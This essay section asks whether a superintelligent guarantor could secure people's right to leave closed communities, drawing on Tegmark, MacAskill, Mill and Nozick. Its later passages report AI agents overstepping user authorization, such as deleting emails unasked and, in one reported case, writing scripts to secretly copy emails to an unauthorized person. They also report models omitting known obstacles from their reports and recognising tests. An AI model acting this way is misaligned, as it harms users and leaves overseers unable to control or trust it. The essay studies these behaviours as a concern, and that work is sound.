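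A maturity test helps a capable 14-year-old, but it gives officials a lot of power. A secular official may think a girl mature because she rejects her parents' religion, and an elder may think her immature for the same reason. The officials who decided which Native American landowners were "competent" had similar power. A fixed age is cruder but harder to abuse. It would probably be best to let everyone leave at 18 without a test, and to let a younger teenager leave if she persuades an independent tribunal that she understands what she is doing. The tribunal should hear her in private, away from her parents, and ask her to explain her reasons and what she would lose.

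The age at which someone may leave can differ from the age at which they gain control of their share. A girl of 15 could move to another island, live on the income from her trust, and receive the capital at 25. If she regretted leaving, she would not have spent or sold everything, and she could try to return, though her community might refuse to have her back.

For consistency, officials who consider one 16-year-old mature enough to leave should also respect another's wish to stay, unless she is in serious danger. Her upbringing surely influenced that wish, as officials may suspect, but upbringing also influenced the other girl's wish to leave. Officials could offer her a few months elsewhere and then ask again, although a devout girl may see even that as a temptation she ought to refuse.

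Some people have an intellectual disability so severe that they will never be able to understand the choice to leave, even as adults. Someone has to decide for such a person where she lives and how to use her share. Her parents may be the best people to do it, but if the settlement appoints all the guardians, nobody independent will notice when it houses her badly and spends her resources on the project. An outside guardian could visit regularly and watch whether she seems frightened or content, which she can show even if she doesn't know that there is anywhere else to live.

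## What a superintelligent guarantee of exit would change

An outside guardian can visit a closed community now and then, but no human official can find everyone who wants to leave or pay for all the help they would need. A superintelligent guarantor might do both. If it made leaving easy for everyone, people might no longer have to choose between letting communities govern themselves and protecting members who suffer under their rules.

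### Three versions of the guarantee

In the text at Slate Star Codex Abridged, the wizard in Alexander's archipelago could enforce peace himself by smiting anyone who starts a war, but he decides that a united government would be more natural. UniGov therefore protects the right to leave on his behalf. Alexander compares its free tickets out to shelters for battered women. He grants that nobody should have to leave home to escape oppression, but he thinks a way out is still a big gain where nobody has managed to end the oppression.

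He also expects the tickets to help people who stay. If a factory's workers can all move to a communally owned factory down the road, the owner may have to allow a union in order to keep any of them. Superintelligence would weaken this part of the argument, because an owner whose machines can run the factory has no need to bargain with workers. Religious leaders might still want people to lead, but some would be content with a smaller and more obedient congregation.

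In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes an AI that openly rules the Earth as a "benevolent dictator" and tries to make human lives go well. Because people want different things, it divides the planet into sectors, including one for learning, another for parties, and many "pious" sectors where it strictly enforces the rules of a particular religion. People start out free to move between sectors whenever they like, and the AI teaches every child that the other sectors exist.

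Some rules apply everywhere, including bans on harming other people and on building a rival superintelligence, and each sector may add its own. The AI lets anyone who breaks a local rule either accept the punishment or leave that sector forever. Tegmark imagines two women who fall in love in a sector where homosexuality carries a prison sentence. If they leave to avoid jail, they will never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too.

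A third proposal starts from the fact that most people already leave the Amish and uncontacted tribes alone. It would sort people into "spheres" by how much technology they want. Someone born into a sphere that had kept to the technology of 2020 might decide at 70 to move to the Moon for rejuvenation treatment rather than die of old age. But the spheres themselves would decide when people could cross between them, and with no guarantor above the spheres, she could die before she got permission. The proposer expects moving to a more advanced sphere to be easier than moving back, and less advanced groups might turn newcomers away.

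### Keeping a society's options open

In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people should aim for a *viatopia* instead of trying to design a perfect society now, because earlier generations' utopias usually look terrible to later ones. A viatopia is an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do in life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. He tentatively suggests that a viatopia would, among other things, keep a wide variety of futures possible.

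MacAskill mentions exit only in a footnote. He says there that Nozick's utopia of many communities, which people are free to leave, could count as a proposal for viatopia, and that Archipelago is similar. His own version relies on individual free choice to let the best societies win out over time.

Preserving many ways of life is different from letting each person choose among them. A thousand communities that never let anyone leave would preserve great variety, while free movement might leave some traditions without members within a generation. But if free choice is supposed to pick out the best societies, people must be able to leave bad ones, and they must stay or leave for good reasons. If people stay somewhere awful because their families live there, or leave somewhere good because an AI talked them into it, a community's population is weak evidence of its merits.

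### The argument from guaranteed exit

The case for thinking that a superintelligence would end the conflict between community authority and internal minorities runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence can remove whatever stops people from leaving.
2. Someone whom nothing stops from leaving stays only if she prefers to.
3. Someone who stays because of an informed preference is not oppressed.
4. So if a superintelligence guarantees exit, communities can govern themselves as they like without oppressing anyone.

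John Stuart Mill took a similar view of the Mormons in *On Liberty* (1859). He strongly disapproved of polygamy, but thought outsiders had no right to stop it by force as long as the Mormons attacked nobody and let dissatisfied people leave. A woman who wanted to leave Utah in the 1850s faced a long and dangerous journey, so his argument should be most persuasive when a superintelligence provides transport for anyone who wants to leave.

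### Which costs can it remove?

Force is the easiest obstacle to remove, because a guarantor stronger than everyone in the settlement can free anyone held there. Transport should also be manageable, though a journey between distant stars could take longer than some people are willing to travel.

Ignorance is harder to overcome. Meliha, who stays because people have misled her about the alternatives, could visit other places in a simulation and talk to women who had moved there. But she would have to be willing to look, and some communities teach that looking is a sin.

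The guarantor could relieve poverty with a grant. A lack of job skills would matter less if machines did all the work, although a newcomer would still have to learn how to live among strangers. If no existing community suited her, the guarantor could build her a house almost anywhere, but she would have neighbours only if other people agreed to live near her or the guarantor created them.

Losing her family is much harder to fix. The guarantor could stop elders from punishing a mother who visits her daughter, but the mother may not want to visit, and if the guarantor ordered her to, the daughter would probably get little comfort from it. The guarantor could instead alter the mother's mind to make her more tolerant, which would be worse than most of what a guarantor is supposed to prevent. The daughter could agree to have her own grief dulled, but she may consider it part of loving her mother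 and not want to lose it.

Faith and identity raise similar problems. If a Hutterite believes that God requires her to live in a community of goods, leaving means failing in a duty, and the guarantor could spare her that failure only by changing her beliefs. Someone from Santa Clara Pueblo could carry her language and memories to another planet, but she couldn't take part in the Pueblo's life from there.

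So the first premise is false as stated. A defender could replace it with the weaker claim that a superintelligence can remove every burden on leaving that other people have no right to impose. This claim is much more plausible, and removing those burdens would greatly improve most dissenters' situation. But some people would then stay because of the burdens that remain.

If the guarantor paid people enough to make up for these losses, it could also tempt contented members to leave. Suppose members of the settlement of 1,000 have no portable shares, and the guarantor has already removed all the exit costs it can. A member then leaves only if outside support exceeds *b* + *c*, the value of staying plus the remaining exit cost. One woman is miserable inside (*b* = 0.2) but would lose her family if she left (*c* = 0.6), while her neighbour is fairly content (*b* = 0.7) and has few ties (*c*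 = 0.1). Both need more than 0.8 units to leave, so any grant large enough to free the woman would also tempt her neighbour, and the settlement could reasonably complain that the guarantor was buying its members. The guarantor could offer each person a different amount, but it would have to judge how unhappy everyone was, and people would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Who admits leavers, and who pays?

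A right to leave is useless to someone no other community will admit. UniGov's capital admits everyone, but it may be a poor substitute for the place the leaver wanted to join.

The AI in Tegmark's scenario lets people move into whatever sector they choose. This is better for leavers, but it takes away communities' power to choose their members, which most of them value highly. If 10,000 atheists moved to a small pious sector, they would have to obey its rules, but its people would no longer live mainly among fellow believers. Community authority and individual freedom would then conflict over entry instead of exit. A sensible compromise is to guarantee everyone some decent place to live and let all other communities choose their members, although unpopular leavers would then have fewer options than popular ones.

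Someone also has to fund the grants for people who leave. Suppose there are ten settlements, each with 1,000 people and 1,000 units, and 100 people leave one of them with grants of half a unit each. If the settlements split the total of 50 units equally, each contributes only 5, but the other nine together contribute 45 units to help people escape from the tenth. If the tenth settlement funds all the grants, it loses the same amount as if each leaver had taken half a unit from it. This would discourage mistreatment, but it would also penalise a monastery whose novices often leave on good terms, and it would give settlements a reason to keep people in through pressure too subtle for the guarantor to notice.

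The people who divide the resources could avoid this by setting aside a reserve before anyone receives a share. If a decent life requires very little compared with the resources available in space, the reserve could be tiny. Every holder would get slightly less, but no community would gain or lose when one of its members left.

### Whether staying shows a preference

Suppose only inertia keeps a woman in the settlement. She means to leave after the harvest, then after her sister's wedding, then when her nephew is older. Thirty years later she is still there, though she never decided that she preferred to stay. A guarantor could regularly ask her what she wants to do, which might help, but asking often enough starts to influence her answer.

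Survey & Range's *The Archipelago* (2026), a short blog post, observes that schemes like this depend on consent and that persuasion, power and desire make consent very hard to understand. Persuasion is a particular problem for a superintelligent guarantor, because the guarantor would need to tell people about their alternatives.

AI systems are already good at changing minds in this way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and were paid to research them.

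The researchers had told the AI to persuade by giving information, which is also how a guarantor would help someone who lacked knowledge. The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more in less time. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

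These results come from conversations with strangers that typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants had much less at stake than someone deciding whether to leave home. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but a guarantor might talk to someone throughout her life. Even a brief change of mind could lead her to leave for good, if she boards a ship that evening and her community won't take her back.

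A guarantor could keep its messages short and let people wait a few months before a move becomes final. The experiments give some support to limiting the length of messages, but a superintelligence might choose 50 words so well that the limit made little difference. It would be safer to have it read everyone the same text, agreed in advance by members of different communities, and then answer only the questions that people ask.

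### Prison by choice

Suppose the women in Tegmark's sector know all about the other sectors, could reach one within an hour and would live comfortably there. One of them stays and goes to jail because her elderly mother refuses to leave. She has made an informed choice, so if the third premise is true, the sector does not oppress her.

Some prisoners might agree. A devout woman could believe she had sinned and accept jail as a monk accepts penance, and outsiders who freed her would be telling her that her judgment about her own life didn't count. But if she thinks the rule is wicked and goes to jail only so that her mother can visit her, she doesn't accept the rule, just as Audrey Martinez didn't accept the Pueblo's.

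People who think the jailed woman is wronged will want the guarantor to protect some liberties inside communities as well as the liberty to leave. Those who don't can accept the third premise. Better transport won't change anyone's mind, because she could already leave within the hour.

The guarantee does help with *adaptive preferences*, the name some philosophers give to preferences people form by coming to want only what they can get. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they must be sour. An outsider may suspect similar reasoning in a woman who says she doesn't want to live elsewhere. But if a guarantor makes it possible for her to leave and lets her try living elsewhere for a while, and she still doesn't want to, the most likely explanation is that she doesn't like life there. Superintelligence could therefore give us much better evidence about who is content.

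### Detecting and defining coercion

The guarantor has to find out when someone is keeping a member from leaving. Locked doors are easy to detect, but a husband can threaten his wife in private. Tegmark's AI has everyone wear a bracelet (or an implant) that can monitor, punish, sedate or kill the wearer. That would catch most threats, but it would also put every family under permanent observation, including families who joined a community to get away from machines.

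Even a very accurate guarantor can often intervene by mistake if coercion is rare. Suppose someone is coercing 10 of the settlement's 1,000 people, and the guarantor judges 99% of cases correctly. It will probably identify all 10, but it will also wrongly suspect about 10 of the other 990, so roughly half its interventions will be errors. A superintelligence might do far better than 99%, at least where everyone agrees about what counts as coercion.

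The guarantor could also watch people less. It might interview every adult once a year, in a room nobody else could observe, and anyone who wanted to leave could do so directly from there. Since everyone would have to attend, going to the interview wouldn't reveal that someone was thinking of leaving. This is roughly how a secret ballot protects voters. The guarantor would miss a woman whom someone had frightened into lying, but it would not monitor families for the rest of the year.

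Even a guarantor that recorded every word would still have to judge what counts as coercion. Suppose a father tells his daughter that if she leaves, he will stop paying for her grandmother's medical care. If he has a duty to pay, he is using the grandmother as a hostage. If he has been paying out of kindness, he may only be declining to continue. The guarantor would have to decide what he owes. Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" gives a starker example, in which an owner who beats his slave every day promises not to do so if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the slave ought to be treated.

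So no guarantor can enforce a right of exit without taking a position on some moral questions. It could keep those positions modest, for instance by acting only against force, threats of force and the withholding of things that someone already owns. Most communities could accept these rules, though the father could still use his kindness to pressure someone not to leave.

### Punishing people and communities

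If a guarantor knows who threatened a leaver, it doesn't need to punish a whole community, as UniGov does when it burns a city. Collective punishment would harm innocent people and probably discourage others from reporting threats. A daughter who fears her father may still love the town, and she might put up with a great deal before making a report that would destroy it.

Punishing individuals is hard to reconcile with a right of exit, because a prisoner can't leave. Tegmark's solution is to let people who break local rules choose banishment instead. The rules against harming others still apply everywhere, so a murderer can't escape punishment by moving. But a community can punish breaches of its own rules only if the offender prefers the punishment to leaving. This greatly limits the community's authority, but the limit seems reasonable.

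His AI also carries out every punishment itself, because a human who punished another would break the universal rule against harm. So it jails people for homosexuality in one sector while protecting their freedom to be gay in another. An authority that runs the prison isn't neutral between the prisoner and the community. The guarantor could leave local punishments to humans, but it would then have to let some people use force on others and check that they stayed within agreed limits.

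### The authority nobody can leave

A settler who dislikes her council can move to another settlement, but moving won't free her from the guarantor, which enforces the same rules there. If a community's authority is acceptable because its members can leave, the guarantor's authority needs some other justification. In Tegmark's scenario, people who want humans to have more control over their society can't leave, and they keep quiet because they know it would be suicidal to challenge the AI.

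Defenders can rightly answer that nobody can leave the present system of states either, since every habitable piece of land has a government. A guarantor that only kept exits open might well be an improvement. But states are weaker than a superintelligence, they compete with each other, and their subjects sometimes overthrow them, so a mistake in the guarantor's rules could last much longer than a mistake in a state's.

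Distance complicates this further. Tegmark points out that a message to the Andromeda galaxy and back would take over five million years, so an AI there couldn't usefully direct daily life here. Each region would need its own guarantor. Even the conquering AI in one of his stories has to plan carefully to coordinate its separate parts. Over a long enough period, two guarantors might come to define coercion differently, and a person who thought her guarantor's definition was wrong would have nobody nearby to appeal to.

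One reply is to give the guarantor as little to do as possible. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a blog post, describes UniGov as an institution whose only job is to protect the right of exit, and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If activists used the agency to promote gay rights in Iran, the post argues, the agency would lose its credibility, Iran would get nuclear weapons, and gay people would gain nothing. Similarly, communities may cooperate with a guarantor if they trust it to do nothing beyond protecting exit.

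This is good advice, but Alexander's UniGov does far more than protect exit. Effective exit also involves education, property and family life, so even a guarantor whose only purpose is to protect exit could end up regulating almost everything. Limiting its methods as well as its purpose would help. For example, its charter could allow it to run embassies, provide transport, pay a fixed grant and stop physical force, but forbid it to alter minds, order relatives to meet or change a community's laws.

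Even then, the guarantor would have to stay stronger than anyone who might want to get rid of it. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises another of Tegmark's cases, the "gatekeeper", a superintelligence that interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from building a second one. In that scenario, this seemingly narrow mandate stops technological progress forever. A guarantor of exit would also block a community that wanted to build its own superintelligence for peaceful reasons.

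### Do current AI systems stay within their authority?

A narrow mandate protects people only if the guarantor keeps to it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether today's AI agents do what a user asks without taking steps the user has not authorised. In their example, Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent makes the list but also deletes some promotional emails. She loses nothing important, but she had not authorised the agent to delete anything.

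The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. In each task, the agent was technically able to overstep but could finish the job without doing so. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.1%, against 19.3% with less). The agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% of runs where someone had planted malicious instructions.

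These rates probably exaggerate how often agents overstep in everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues based the tasks on situations in which agents had already gone wrong. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% when they didn't. But the agents may already have been more cautious in the runs where they asked. A guarantor could also ask before acting, but the people it asked would need the power to refuse.

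Training meant to make a system safer can have side effects. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to someone who had no right to see them. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came partly from training the model to resist hidden instructions planted by attackers. In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks how people can keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

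People would also have to know what the guarantor was doing. OpenAI found that two of its latest models behaved much like their predecessor on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the company's safety report. The larger model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, since each approach has shortcomings. The guarantor's reports might be the only news outsiders got from a remote settlement, so an omission could hide a great deal.

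This evidence counts against the hope that a more capable system will respect limits just because it understands them better. We can't use it to estimate how likely a superintelligence is to exceed its mandate, because its makers might train it in a completely different way, and anyone who assumes that it is aligned has already assumed that it will do what its makers meant.

### Giving up the right to leave

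A dieter on Alexander's island wants a rule that will still bind him when he is tempted, and some people might want to be bound in this way for life. A nun could feel that her vows were more serious, or a couple that their marriage was more secure, if leaving were impossible. A guarantor that respects people's choices would need a reason to stop them from giving up their right of exit.

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that respect for freedom can't require us to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. His reason was that we leave people alone because we value their freedom, and someone who makes this contract uses his freedom to give up all future use of it. Nozick disagreed and thought a free society would let people make such contracts.

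Mill's argument needs some care, because few of us would forbid many other choices that people can't undo, such as having a child. But someone who sells himself into slavery puts every later decision in the hands of a person whose interests may be opposed to his. A promise never to leave a community comes close to this if the community can change its rules afterwards. A promise to stay for a month under fixed rules is much less worrying.

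Superintelligence makes a lifelong promise harder to defend in one way, because people might live for thousands of years. A woman of 900 may have little in common with the 20-year-old she was when she signed. The guarantor might predict quite accurately who would regret signing, and it could turn those people away. But it would then be deciding who was fit to make a promise, and some people would rather risk regret than have a machine tell them what they will want.

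Another, simpler reason to refuse is that if members could give up the right to leave, any community that wanted to keep people in would make this a condition of joining, and the guarantee would fail where people most needed it. The community would put the most pressure on those who had grown up there and had nowhere else they wanted to be.

Someone who breaks the promise may still owe something to the people who relied on it, even if the guarantor refuses to enforce it. Mill objected to Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that either partner should be able to end a marriage just by saying so, arguing that people who encourage others to build their lives around a promise take on obligations to them. A settler who had promised to work on the project for 50 years might owe the others some of her resources if she left after ten. The guarantor could let her leave the same day and still make her hand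 over what she owed, as long as she kept enough to live on.
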